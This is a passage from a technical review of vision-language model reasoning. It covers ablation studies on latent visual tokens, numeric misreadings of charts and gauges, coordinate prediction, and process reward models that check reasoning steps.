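The sum over $t$ is ordinary next-word prediction. Here $x$ is the image and question, $y_t$ is one of the $T$ text tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $z$ stands for the latent vectors in the model's input. The sum over $k$ penalizes the distance between each of the $K$ vectors the model generates, $\hat z_k$, and its target, $z^*_k$, as measured by $\ell$ and weighted by $\gamma$.

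During this stage, many models receive the target vectors as input instead of their own. A later stage drops the targets and trains the model only on its text output, usually with reinforcement learning.

### Replacing the vectors

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four models of this kind (LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn) with 3 or 7 billion parameters. They replaced each model's vectors with random noise, with zeros, or with the encoding of a crop from an unrelated image. They also closed the latent block as soon as it opened, so the model got no vectors.

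On V* and on BLINK, a set of perception questions, at least one replacement left each model's accuracy within two points of normal. One such replacement is enough to show that the model didn't need its own vectors to reach that accuracy.

The table shows results on VisCoT, a set of questions with boxes marking the relevant part of each image. The boxes let Viveiros and colleagues supply the correct vectors too. The LanteRn figures were measured after reinforcement learning, and the Monet figures before it.

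| Accuracy on VisCoT (%) | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own vectors | 62 | 73 | 83 | 76 |
| Vectors from an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 82 | 75 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 82 | 71 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 41 |
| No vectors | 60 | 78 | 82 | 78 |
| Correct vectors | 63 | 77 | 83 | 77 |

Replacing Monet's vectors with zeros cut its accuracy from 76% to 41%, but it scored 78% with no vectors at all. The zeros must therefore have disrupted the model, since it evidently didn't need the information in the vectors.

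The same problem may explain a disagreement about another model, UniVLR. *UniVLR* (2026) reports that setting the model's vectors to zero lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2% on part of HR-Bench 8K, and treats this as evidence that they carry relevant information. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, replaced the vectors with ones from a blank image, ones from a question with a different answer, or noise of matching size. Accuracy changed by at most half a point. These replacements are closer than zeros to the vectors the model normally receives, so they better test whether the contents matter.

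### Crops that add nothing new

The correct vectors barely helped the four models either, so the quality of the vectors can't be the whole explanation. Viveiros and colleagues suspected the training data. A crop of the orange bar contains only information that is already in the chart, so a model that can see the chart gains little from learning to use a compressed copy of one part of it.

To test whether hidden visual tokens do any reasoning, researchers trained versions of LanteRn on different data. As a control, they trained other copies with meaningless placeholder tokens, which give the model the same number of extra steps but no helper image. On ordinary images, the control was as accurate as the model with correct vectors.

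They then masked the part of the input image that the question was about but left it visible in the helper image, so the model could get the information only from the vectors.

A third dataset used no crops. Each problem shows a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation, and the model must apply the same rotation to another shape, choosing from four options. The helper image shows the rotation, which the model would otherwise have to work out.

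| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary images | Needed region masked | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct vectors | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| Vectors from an unrelated helper image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Control trained with placeholders | 79 | 59 | 34 |

When the needed region was masked, the model scored 75% with correct vectors and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. On the rotated shapes, the gap was more than 50 points. This is good evidence that a model can learn to use latent vectors when they contain information it can't easily get from the image.

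The model had learned to use correct vectors, but in ordinary use it has to generate its own, and it had not learned to do that. On the rotated shapes, its accuracy with its own vectors was 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing and no better than the control's 34%.

### Vectors that barely vary

Viveiros and colleagues found that the generated vectors had collapsed into a narrow range. The vectors a model generated for different VisCoT questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.98, depending on the model, where 1 is the maximum. For every model except Monet, the target vectors were much more varied, with average similarities of 0.22 to 0.60. Monet's targets were nearly identical, at 0.96, so it was trained to produce similar vectors.

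Vectors can be very similar and still carry useful information. The correct vectors for the rotated shapes had a similarity of 0.90, and the model used them to reach 86%.

In a more informative test, the researchers ranked the targets for all 300 questions by their similarity to each generated vector. The right target was among the closest ten at most 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. Successive vectors within a chain also grew more alike, partly because errors build up as each step starts from the one before.

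*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar collapse three months earlier in LVR, Monet and a model trained to plan routes around obstacles. LVR's vectors became nearly identical by the second step and Monet's by the fifth. Replacing all of Monet's vectors with one fixed vector raised accuracy by 0.5 points on V* and lowered it by 1.0 on HR-Bench 4K and 0.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

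They also tested what Monet's vectors contain, using 30 new questions about the same parts of the V* images. Given only the vectors, Monet did worse than models that guessed from the question's text. With the original image, it answered 23 of the 30 correctly. The test is small. Monet had also never learned to answer from vectors alone, so it may have missed information they contained.

The later experiments with correct vectors show that poor vector quality does not fully explain why models ignore the vectors, although the earlier findings alone would fit that explanation.

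Li and colleagues' alternative, CapImagine, puts the visual steps into words. They replaced each helper image in Monet's training data with a description of what it showed, then trained a model on the resulting text. The model beat Monet by 4.0 points on HR-Bench 8K and 4.9 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Readers can compare such descriptions with the image, which they can't do with vectors. But the text may describe a zoom or a highlight that never happened, as the student model's account of a distant traffic light did.

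### Markers and attention

Models with latent tokens score slightly higher than similar models without them. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 65.8% on four benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning, and 66.5% to 67.8% after fine-tuning with latent tokens. They investigate where the gain comes from if the vectors' contents hardly matter.

MVH is a model designed to give its vectors the best chance of storing visual information. Its training targets summarise the whole helper image and add details relevant to the question. MVH's vectors varied more between questions than those of ILVR or Monet, but its answers depended on its vectors no more than the other models' answers did on theirs. In tests of two versions each of MVH, ILVR and Monet, replacing the vectors' contents changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

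Guo and colleagues also blanked the image and gave MVH the vectors it had produced while the image was visible. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 27.6%, compared with 84.5% when the image was visible, although few questions were suitable for this test. When they replaced the vectors for one question with those from another, the models gave the answer the new vectors should have supported only 5.3% to 12.7% of the time, which is below chance.

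The markers around the vectors mattered more. Guo and colleagues took the questions that a model solved with latent tokens but missed without them, and retested the model with only the opening and closing markers. Most versions of MVH and ILVR still solved 78% to 100% of these questions. The markers seem to work as a learned signal that changes how the model processes what follows, as a particular phrase in a prompt might.

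The latent steps may also affect the model's attention to the image. In MVH and ILVR, attention concentrated on fewer parts of the image during the latent steps than during the answer. This difference was much smaller in Monet. To test whether it mattered, the researchers imposed the attention pattern from the latent steps on the model. This had an effect, but focusing attention just as narrowly on a random location worked about as well. Narrower attention may therefore help, but the experiment gives no good evidence that the latent steps direct it to the right place.

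### Training answers to depend on the vectors

Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, explain why ordinary training lets a model ignore its vectors. Let $y$ be the text still to come, $x$ the image and question, $t$ the text so far and $z$ the vectors. The model ignores the vectors when

$$P(y \mid x, t, z) = P(y \mid x, t)$$

Next-word prediction doesn't penalise a model for ignoring its hidden visual tokens, because it scores the words and not how the model arrived at them. Training the tokens' vectors to resemble a helper image's encoding doesn't prevent this either, because the model can still generate the later text without using them.

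Luo and colleagues' remedy, AnchorSim, compares the model's next-word predictions with the earlier vectors visible and with them masked:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} - \lambda\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{visible}},\, p_{\text{masked}})$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical, so training rewards the model for making them differ. That alone could reward vectors that change the text in useless ways, so the term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ trains the model to imitate a slowly updated copy of itself that has been given the right answer. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

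To test the result, they altered the first block of vectors and had the model rewrite the rest of its chain. This changed 29% to 37% of AnchorSim's answers, compared with 15% to 17% for a latent model trained in the ordinary way, and lowered AnchorSim's accuracy by up to 9 points. Altering the text changed about the same share of answers in both models, so AnchorSim wasn't simply more fragile overall. AnchorSim's average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 62.4%, compared with 59.7% for the ordinary latent model.

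Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, instead train the model's own vectors to resemble the relevant part of the image more than parts of other images. Replacing the eight vectors that the answer attended to most lowered the probability of the right answer by 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for LVR, but the effect is still modest. The method also improved accuracy in the largest model they trained, which has 235 billion parameters.

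Park and colleagues' model, CVRR, updates the internal vectors for the words of the question instead of generating extra tokens. These vectors already contain information from the image, and the model uses the image again as it updates them several times. It then discards everything else that came from the image, so it must answer from the updated vectors.

CVRR scored 81.2% on V*. Six existing latent models, retrained under the same restriction, reached at most 39.8%, close to the 37.2% CVRR scored with no visual information. To check what information CVRR's vectors contained, Park and colleagues used pairs of similar images with the same question but different answers. Giving the model the vectors from the other image in the pair cut accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%. The answers evidently depended on the image information in the vectors.

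The repeated updates account for less of this than the headline result suggests. A version of CVRR without them still scored 75.4% on V*, because the first part of the network had already done most of the visual processing. The updates helped more on MMVP, where they raised the share of image pairs with both questions answered correctly from 22.7% to 52.7%.

Oddin's vectors also affect its output. Ko and colleagues started from SenseNova-U1.5, a model that can draw, and had it solve puzzles whose answer is a picture, such as joining dots in order. Oddin draws only the final picture. It averaged 65% accuracy on seven kinds of puzzle, compared with 52% when the original model drew every step. However, Oddin had trained on about 17,000 successful solutions to these puzzles. Without a model that had the same training but still drew every step, we can't tell how much the vectors contributed to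 the gain.

Oddin starts every latent block from the same four learned vectors instead of feeding its internal vectors back. Anything specific to the puzzle arises as the network processes those four vectors. When the researchers hid all the blocks from the final drawing step, accuracy fell close to zero on three kinds of puzzle, though hiding them might simply have disrupted the drawing. The early blocks mattered more for joining dots, and the later ones mattered more for a puzzle about spinning objects. This is better evidence that different blocks do different work, but it comes from only 30 problems of each kind.

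### Translating vectors into words or regions

If an answer doesn't depend on a latent vector, the vector can't have caused an error in the answer and doesn't help explain it. A vector that does affect the answer is a bigger problem, because it may misrepresent the image and a person can't read it to check. Replacing the vector can show that the answer depends on it, but not what information it contains.

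Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, train Qwen2.5-VL to translate its own vectors. The model produces three vectors, corresponding to a summary, a description of the image and the reasoning. In a separate pass, it receives a vector without the image or question and has to write out the matching step. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid x, z) - \frac{1}{|c_i|}\log P(c_i \mid z_i)$$

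Here $a$ is the answer, $x$ is the image and question, and $z$ is all three vectors. $c_i$ is a written step from a worked solution, $z_i$ is the vector for that step, and the vertical bars give the length in tokens. Hiding the image during translation prevents the model from just describing it again. But training rewards a translation for matching the worked solution, regardless of how the model reached its own answer. And because the model still has access to the image when it answers, even an accurate translation doesn't show that the answer came from the vector.

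This problem occurs in practice in text-only models. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) looked for the intermediate results of sums in the vectors of CODI, a small model that reasons in latent space. They found them, but found even more in a control model that used learned placeholders instead of feeding its vectors back. They also removed the vectors from another latent model, Coconut. Its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on questions about routes through a graph, even though the vectors for the graph questions contained patterns that looked like a search for the answer.

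By contrast, *CALR* (2026) describes a latent system that needed its vectors to answer but did just as well with vectors from another problem. Decoding the vectors recovered no chain of thought. They worked as a control signal, much like the markers in MVH.

Some methods turn vectors into something visual. *TTE-Flash* (2026) takes a model that matches images with text and decodes its latent tokens into both written reasoning and pictures. Its evidence for the pictures is a set of selected examples, and an image generator can add plausible details that the vectors don't contain. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower method, in which a decoder trained on regions marked by annotators turns each latent token into an outline on the original image. If the model is counting chairs, a reader can check whether each token marks a different chair. Like a bounding box, the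 outline shows which part of the image a step refers to, but not what the model inferred from it.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a more convincing check, though on text-only reasoning. Its decoder recovered every expected intermediate result, in the right order, for about half the questions. When an edit to a question changed an intermediate value, the decoded reasoning usually contained the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the comparison models.

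For a chart with bars at 38 and 53, the equivalent would be to redraw the orange bar at 58 instead of 53 and see whether the decoded text and the answer both change. Even if they did, each might depend on the redrawn chart independently. The experimenter could rule this out by putting the vectors from the redrawn chart into a run with the original chart. If the answer changed from 15 to 20, the vectors must have carried the new height.

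## What happens to numbers read from an image?

A sentence such as "the orange bar is at 53" is easier to check than a hidden vector because it gives a definite value. How to check a number depends on where it came from. Some numbers in a chain are readings, which the model takes from a chart, gauge or diagram. Others are coordinates, which give the location of something in the image, or results, which the model computes from other numbers.

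A reviewer can compare a number read from an image with the source data or a second reading, measure how much the region marked by coordinates overlaps the true region, and check a calculated result by redoing the arithmetic.

A model can make a reading easier to check by breaking it down into coordinates and a calculation. Suppose the 0 mark on the chart's axis is 400 pixels from the top of the image and the 60 mark is 100 pixels from the top, so each unit takes up 5 pixels. If the orange bar ends 135 pixels from the top, its value is

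$$\frac{400 - 135}{5} = 53$$

A reader can mark those three positions on the chart and redo the division. If the model writes only "53", the reader has to measure the bar without its help.

### How misreadings spread

A calculator can check a model's arithmetic, but not whether the model read the numbers correctly from the image. Suppose two bars in a chart have values of 53 and 38. If the model reads them as 63 and 48, its subtraction passes this check and the answer, 15, is correct because the errors cancel. If it misreads only the first bar, 63 minus 38 also passes, but the answer, 25, is wrong.

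The risk grows with the number of values a question needs. If a model reads each value correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both bars right about 90% of the time. For four values, the figure is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

Errors on the same chart are probably not independent, though. A model that mistakes one gridline for the next may misread every bar by the same amount. In the extreme case, it reads either all four values correctly or all four wrongly, so the chance that all four are correct stays at 95%.

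Shared errors cancel for some questions but not others. If a model reads blue as 48 instead of 38 and orange as 63 instead of 53, the difference is still right, but the sum is 111 instead of 91, and the increase from blue to orange is 31% instead of 39%.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that models make errors that cancel out. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the small divisions on a measuring cylinder incorrectly, then made a second mistake that offset the first, and gave the right volume.

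### Testing reading and calculation separately

A wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the model misread the chart or miscalculated. To separate the two errors, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, start with two values on which a chart's data table and its annotations agree. They then generate a question that requires the model to compare, subtract or add those values.

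In separate tests, each model reads the two values from the chart, computes the answer from the correct values without seeing the chart, and answers directly from the chart without writing out any reasoning. In a two-call version, the model first reads the values and then computes the answer from its own readings. The table shows results on 1,077 questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Reading the values | Computing from correct values | Answering directly | Two calls |
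|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 99.5 | 65.6 | 90.6 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5 | 94.3 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3 | 97.6 | 66.6 | 90.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 61.6 | 82.1 |

All five models were worse at reading than at computing. But in 40% to 76% of their wrong direct answers, they passed separate reading and computing tests on the same question, so their main difficulty was doing both at once. Such cases were less common on 443 questions written by people, making up 23% of Qwen2.5-VL's wrong direct answers and 13% of Molmo2's.

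Four of the models had higher two-call accuracy than reading accuracy, so some of their right answers must have come from readings that counted as wrong. For MiniCPM, this happened on at least 4.9% of the questions. Many of these questions probably asked for a comparison, where a misreading doesn't always change the answer. For example, a bar misread as 63 is still taller than one at 38.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of each model on the same questions, but trained each copy to write something different. Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.1% when it learned to write only the answer, 92.0% when it wrote the values first, and 84.9% when it wrote them after the answer. It scored 85.2% when it wrote a meaningless placeholder before the answer. This is fairly good evidence that the written values influenced the answers, because they helped only when they came first. Writing out the calculation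 as well helped mainly with multi-step arithmetic, where it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 68.4% to 83.5%.

Even then, 2.7% to 6.3% of the right answers on charts came with at least one wrong value. On a mixed set that included counting objects in scenes, the range was 6.9% to 18.2%.

### What stronger models get wrong

For stronger models, most of the evidence comes from people who sort wrong answers by cause. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos that contain charts, does this for 120 wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 36.7% of them, the model misread a value or some text, such as reading a sales total for the Nintendo Wii as 45 million when the chart showed about 20 million. In another 37.5%, the model misjudged what the evidence supported. Only one answer (0.8%) was wrong purely because of arithmetic.

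*HakushoBench* (2026) tests models on charts and tables from Japanese government white papers. Of 50 Gemini 3 Pro answers graded as wrong, 22 were perception errors and 3 were reasoning errors. Another 22 were graded as wrong because the reference answer was ambiguous or the grader made a mistake, so the model's score understated its accuracy.

Reasoning errors were more common on *MMGist* (2026), which covers a much wider range of tasks. Faulty inference from correctly perceived content accounted for 41.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors, misperception for 22.8% and miscalculation for 7.5%. Across five models, more reasoning effort raised scores on the perception tasks by at most 3.1%.

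These categories differ between studies, and people can judge where a model went wrong only from what it wrote. If its chain of thought leaves out what determined the answer, they may attribute the error to the wrong step.

Models misread numbers far less often when the image shows them as printed digits. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate phone apps. In its most number-heavy app, a shopping app full of prices and discounts, a manual check of 1,287 steps found one reading error. Nearly all the failures came from how the agents used the numbers.

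### Gauges, clocks and professional charts

Reading a needle or a curve means estimating a value from a position. Lin and colleagues tested this with 1,272 photographs and 1,170 synthetic images of measuring instruments, and accepted any value within a set range. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of 18 models. On the photographs, it gave the right unit 96.2% of the time but the right value only 30.7% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 80.2% on digital displays, 31.5% on dials and 21.9% on linear scales such as rulers.

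Extra thinking made little difference to the scores of the six models tested with and without it, and detailed instructions on how to read each instrument raised Gemini's score by only 1.6 points. The errors evidently came from locating the needle or the marks too imprecisely, not from using the wrong procedure.

Some models also tended to give familiar values. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of the clock photographs. If another model learned the same bias from similar training images, asking it for a second reading wouldn't expose the error.

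Those models date from 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a best model score of 50.1% on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, compared with 90.1% for people. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, April 2026) found that GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro still had trouble following needles and interpreting scales in videos of moving gauges.

Chartography, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests models on specialist charts such as survival curves and wind maps. Professionals wrote the questions and set a range of acceptable answers for each chart. On a child growth chart, for example, the answer is 100.5 cm, and anything from 100 to 101 cm is accepted. When the benchmark launched, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. Newer models have done better.

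Surge AI describes many failures in which the model chose the right curve and formula but misread one input. Longer reasoning often left the misreading uncorrected, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that models often adopt a false chart value inserted into their chains of thought.

### Comparing two answers

When the source data aren't available, a system can produce two answers and check further when they disagree. Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-9B on ChartQA, a standard set of chart questions. The model answers once directly and once after writing out its readings and calculations. If the answers differ, a trained selector receives the chart, the question and both answers, labeled to show which one came from written reasoning.

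This raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.4%, but the selector doesn't seem to have reread the chart much. Accuracy was still 90.3% with the chart hidden, and putting the label on the other answer cut the number of mistakes it corrected from 125 to 16. Most of the gain therefore came from clues other than the chart. Access to the chart mainly kept the selector from rejecting direct answers that were already right.

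### Turning the chart into a table or program

A more common remedy is to convert the chart into structured data and leave the arithmetic to software. For the two-bar chart, the model might write a table with "blue: 48" and "orange: 63", then a program that subtracts one from the other. *From Data to Insights* (2026) uses this approach to summarise charts, with the data in a Python dictionary. *ExpliCIT-QA* (2025) applies it to pictures of tables and runs the calculation in Python or SQL, a database language.

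This removes arithmetic slips. It also makes the result depend on the written calculation, which ordinary text can't guarantee. If someone changes 63 to 68 in the table, the model's answer becomes 20, as long as the program uses the table's values and the model reports the program's output.

Code ensures only that the calculation is faithful, although *ExpliCIT-QA* presents it as a way to ensure faithful reasoning. The code doesn't show whether the model read 63 from the bar, took it from a caption or guessed it. It also runs without error if the model chose the wrong two bars or added instead of subtracting, although a person who reads the code can catch those mistakes.

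The conversion can also leave things out. *From Data to Insights* notes that tables often lose a chart's finer details. *ChartReasoner* (2025) instead converts charts into code for a charting library, which records the layout as well as the values, and calls the reasoning over this code "lossless". That claim is too strong if it includes the conversion. A model that misreads 53 as 63 will write 63 into the code, and the true value is lost.

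*Visual Programmability* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose, for each question, between writing code and reasoning directly from the picture. Direct reasoning is meant for charts that would lose important information if converted to code.

*RECODE* (2025) addresses misreadings more directly. The model writes code that redraws the chart, and a critic helps it select and refine the best version. If the model read the axis correctly but transcribed the bars as 48 and 63, the redrawn bars would be too tall. If it misread the axis labels instead, the bars could match perfectly and only the labels would differ, so the comparison has to include them.

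### Coordinates as numbers instead of text

Models usually write coordinates as text, and ordinary training doesn't account for how far apart two numbers are. Suppose the left edge of a box should be at pixel 310. Both "311" and "910" have one wrong digit, so training may penalise them about equally, even though the first is off by 1 pixel and the second by 600.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Images as Continuous Actions*, avoid this by having the model output the four coordinates directly as numbers. Their method is called Numerical Visual Chain-of-Thought (NV-CoT). When the model is about to give a box, its internal vector $h$ goes through a small added layer:

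$$\mu = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2) = Wh$$

Each row of $W$ holds the learned weights for one coordinate. Software then crops the image at $\mu$ and returns the crop, as it does for DeepEyes.

If the training data include a correct box $b^*$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.3\,\lVert \mu - b^* \rVert^2$$

The first term is ordinary next-word prediction, and the second grows with the distance between the two boxes. An error of 600 pixels now increases the loss far more than an error of 1 pixel. Absolute distances worked slightly better than squared distances.

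Without correct boxes, Zhao and colleagues use reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward as DeepEyes. This requires a variety of attempts, so the model also outputs a spread, $\sigma$, and each attempt $i$ uses a box $b_i$ drawn at random around $\mu$. In the version that draws boxes from a normal distribution, each attempt initially pushes $\mu$ in the direction

$$A_i\,\frac{b_i - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

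where $A_i$ is positive if the attempt scored better than the others on the same question. If a box further to the left led to a better score, the model learns to place its box further left. After training, it uses $\mu$ without the random variation.

The table compares NV-CoT with two models that write coordinates as text. Vis-CoT was trained on correct boxes, and DeepEyes was trained with reinforcement learning. Every model could zoom once per question.

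| | Coordinates as text | NV-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Vis-CoT, overlap with the correct box (%) | 47.3 | 59.5 |
| Vis-CoT, accuracy on V* (%) | 78.5 | 82.2 |
| DeepEyes, accuracy on V* (%) | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| DeepEyes, accuracy on HR-Bench 4K (%) | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| DeepEyes, accuracy on HR-Bench 8K (%) | 70.4 | 72.0 |

The boxes improved considerably, but the answers less so. DeepEyes's gain on V* was five of 191 questions, and it shrank to 1.5 points when the models could zoom repeatedly. The spread was smaller on average in successful attempts, so a large spread might be a sign of a doubtful box. But an average doesn't show how reliable that sign would be for a single box.

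Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that better coordinates don't help a model that misunderstands the image.

### Does a correct box show that the model used the region?

A correct box is evidence that the model can locate something, but the model may base its answer on something else. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) tests this in small video-language models by blacking out the boxes they cite in their reasoning. On CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of moving objects, this made 9.7% of the correct answers wrong across five models. Blacking out boxes of the same size at random positions in the same frames made 4.5% wrong.

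The answers therefore depended more on the cited regions than on random ones. But about 90% of the answers stayed the same without the cited regions, perhaps because other frames still showed the same objects.

Random boxes are also a weak comparison, because in a sparse scene they mostly cover background. One model tested on NExT-QA, another set of video questions, cited boxes that mostly missed the objects they were supposed to mark. The model appeared to depend on the regions it cited, but this effect disappeared in a stricter comparison that accounted for the difference between objects and background.

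Even a large effect wouldn't establish that the written coordinates contributed to the answer. A model could read the orange bar, reach its answer, and write a correct box as a by-product. To test the coordinates, an experimenter would have to change them in the chain while keeping the image the same. In a model that zooms, this also changes the crop, so a different answer could be due to either the coordinates or the crop.

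## Can a checker find the wrong step?

Redoing a sum and comparing a reading with the source data each work on only one kind of step. A process reward model (PRM) is more general. It takes the image, the question, the steps so far and a new step, and estimates the probability that the new step is correct.

A low step score can show where a chain went wrong, and a chain's average score can rank it against other solutions to the same question. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) that later work uses as a baseline. They had InternVL2.5-8B write eight solutions to each question and kept the one with the highest average score. Accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 32.8% to 41.2%. Taking the most common of the eight answers, which needs no checker, gave 38.8%.

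### Labels from counting right answers

A PRM learns from examples of correct and incorrect steps. Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Gao and colleagues used Monte Carlo labels. They cut a solution off after step $i$, had a model complete it 16 times, and calculated

$$mc_i = \frac{\text{completions with the right answer}}{\text{all completions}}$$

If even one completion succeeded, they labelled the step correct. This gave them about 2 million labelled steps, roughly 10% of them incorrect.

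A model can still reach the right answer after making a false statement. In the earlier two-bar chart, the blue bar is at 38, the orange bar to its right is at 53, and the question is about the difference. The counts in this table are invented.

| First step | True? | Right answers out of 16 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue is at 38 and orange is at 53 | Yes | 16 | Correct |
| Orange is to the left of blue | No | 15 | Correct |
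| Blue is at 48 and orange is at 63 | No | 14 | Correct |
| Blue is at 38 and orange is at 63 | No | 2 | Correct |

The subtraction doesn't depend on the order of the bars, so later steps don't use the false claim in the second row. In the third row, the two errors cancel. In the last row, most completions answer 25, but two read the chart again and answer 15, which is enough for the label "correct".

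It doesn't take much recovery to produce a wrong label. If each completion independently has a 10% chance of recovering from a false step, the chance that at least one of the 16 does so is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

Hard questions produce the opposite mistake. If completions succeed only 5% of the time even after a correct step, all 16 fail with probability $0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$, and the correct step is labeled incorrect. In one training example, about the date on a letter, the solution opens with a harmless statement that it will find the date in steps. Only one of the 16 completions from there succeeded. If that one had also failed, the statement would have been labeled incorrect.

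*SCAN* (2025) attributes such errors mainly to the limitations of the model that completes the solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that the labels depend on which model is used and overstate the quality of steps when the model corrects itself. A model that is better at rechecking the image could therefore produce worse labels for false visual claims.

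Requiring more than one success also rejects more correct steps on hard questions, so it doesn't solve the problem. When Wang, Gao and colleagues tried stricter cutoffs, their PRM got slightly worse at finding errors. Labelling a step by whether it raised $mc$ above its previous value worked much worse.

Label errors matter less for ranking solutions than for locating wrong steps. In text-only mathematics, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, a language model's labels and human labels. The PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels were the best at ranking solutions and the worst at detecting wrong steps, and those trained on human labels were the reverse. A PRM that picks good answers may therefore still be poor at finding wrong steps.

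Wang, Gao and colleagues built VisualProcessBench to measure error detection directly. It contains 26,950 human-labelled steps from 2,866 solutions, most of them to maths problems. A model's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for incorrect steps. Random guessing scores 50. InternVL2.5-8B marked nearly every step as correct, so it scored 76.8 on correct steps but 19.2 on incorrect ones, an average of 48. VisualPRM scored 62.0, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

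### Good at sums, poor at relations

In *RelPRM*, Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) looked for the kinds of error that VisualPRM misses. They took 100 questions from VisualProcessBench and wrote two steps for each, one about a visual relation and one containing a calculation. They then made a wrong version of each step by changing only the relation or only the numerical result.

One question shows a triangle with a marked angle of 60°. Changing "20 cos(60°) = 10" to "20 cos(60°) = 11" cut VisualPRM's score from 0.818 to 0.037, but describing the side next to the angle as the side opposite it raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963. Across the 100 questions, VisualPRM scored the correct version above the one with a wrong calculation 95 times, but above the one with a wrong relation only 64 times, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

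Gui and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Monte Carlo labels. That fits the example above, where a false claim about the order of the bars doesn't make the answer wrong. But weak perception could produce the same gap even with perfect labels, because a model can check the cosine from the text alone, while it has to look at the triangle to check the relation.

Their remedy starts with a program that generates a scene as data, including the objects, their positions, the arrows between them and any values, and then draws the picture. The program can check a statement such as "E is to the left of R" against the data, without analyzing the picture or checking the final answer. The scenes cover four groups of relations: positions, comparisons of size or value, rankings, and connections in a graph.

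For each picture, the program writes one correct chain and one with a planted error. It checks every step separately, so a valid subtraction counts as correct even if it follows a misreading. The program also edits the picture and checks the same sentences again. For example, moving R may make "E is to the left of R" false while "C points to D" stays true. The training set contains 108,000 pictures and about 1.7 million step labels.

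Gui and colleagues trained VisualPRM further on these chains and some of its original data. They used two training methods in addition to the ordinary labels.

The first helps the model find the relevant part of a crowded picture. The model scores the same step twice, once with the full picture and once with irrelevant objects hidden. If the second judgment is right and gives the right label a higher probability than the first does, training moves the first judgment towards the second. The simplified picture must keep everything the step depends on. For "A is the longest line", for example, it must keep every line that A is compared with.

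The second method uses the edited pictures. Let $z_+$ be the model's raw score for a sentence with a picture that makes it true, and $z_-$ its score for the same sentence with a picture that makes it false. The loss is

$$\max(0,\ 1 - (z_+ - z_-))$$

If the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is 0.7, and it is zero when the gap between the scores is at least 1. A model that scores the sentence by its wording alone gives the same score both times, so its loss is 1. Two smaller terms keep the score steady when an edit doesn't affect the sentence, and make the score change by a similar amount when the sentence is reworded.

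RelPRM ranked 82 of the 100 relation pairs correctly, up from 64, and 97 of the calculation pairs. Guessing would score 50 on each type. RelPRM gave the correct description of the triangle a score of 0.943 and the false one 0.426. RelProcessBench is the researchers' own test, made with the same program. The next table separates the effect of the new labels from the effect of the two methods.

| Score | VisualPRM | New labels only | RelPRM |
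|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProcessBench | 62.0 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| RelProcessBench | 58.6 | 65.1 | 68.4 |

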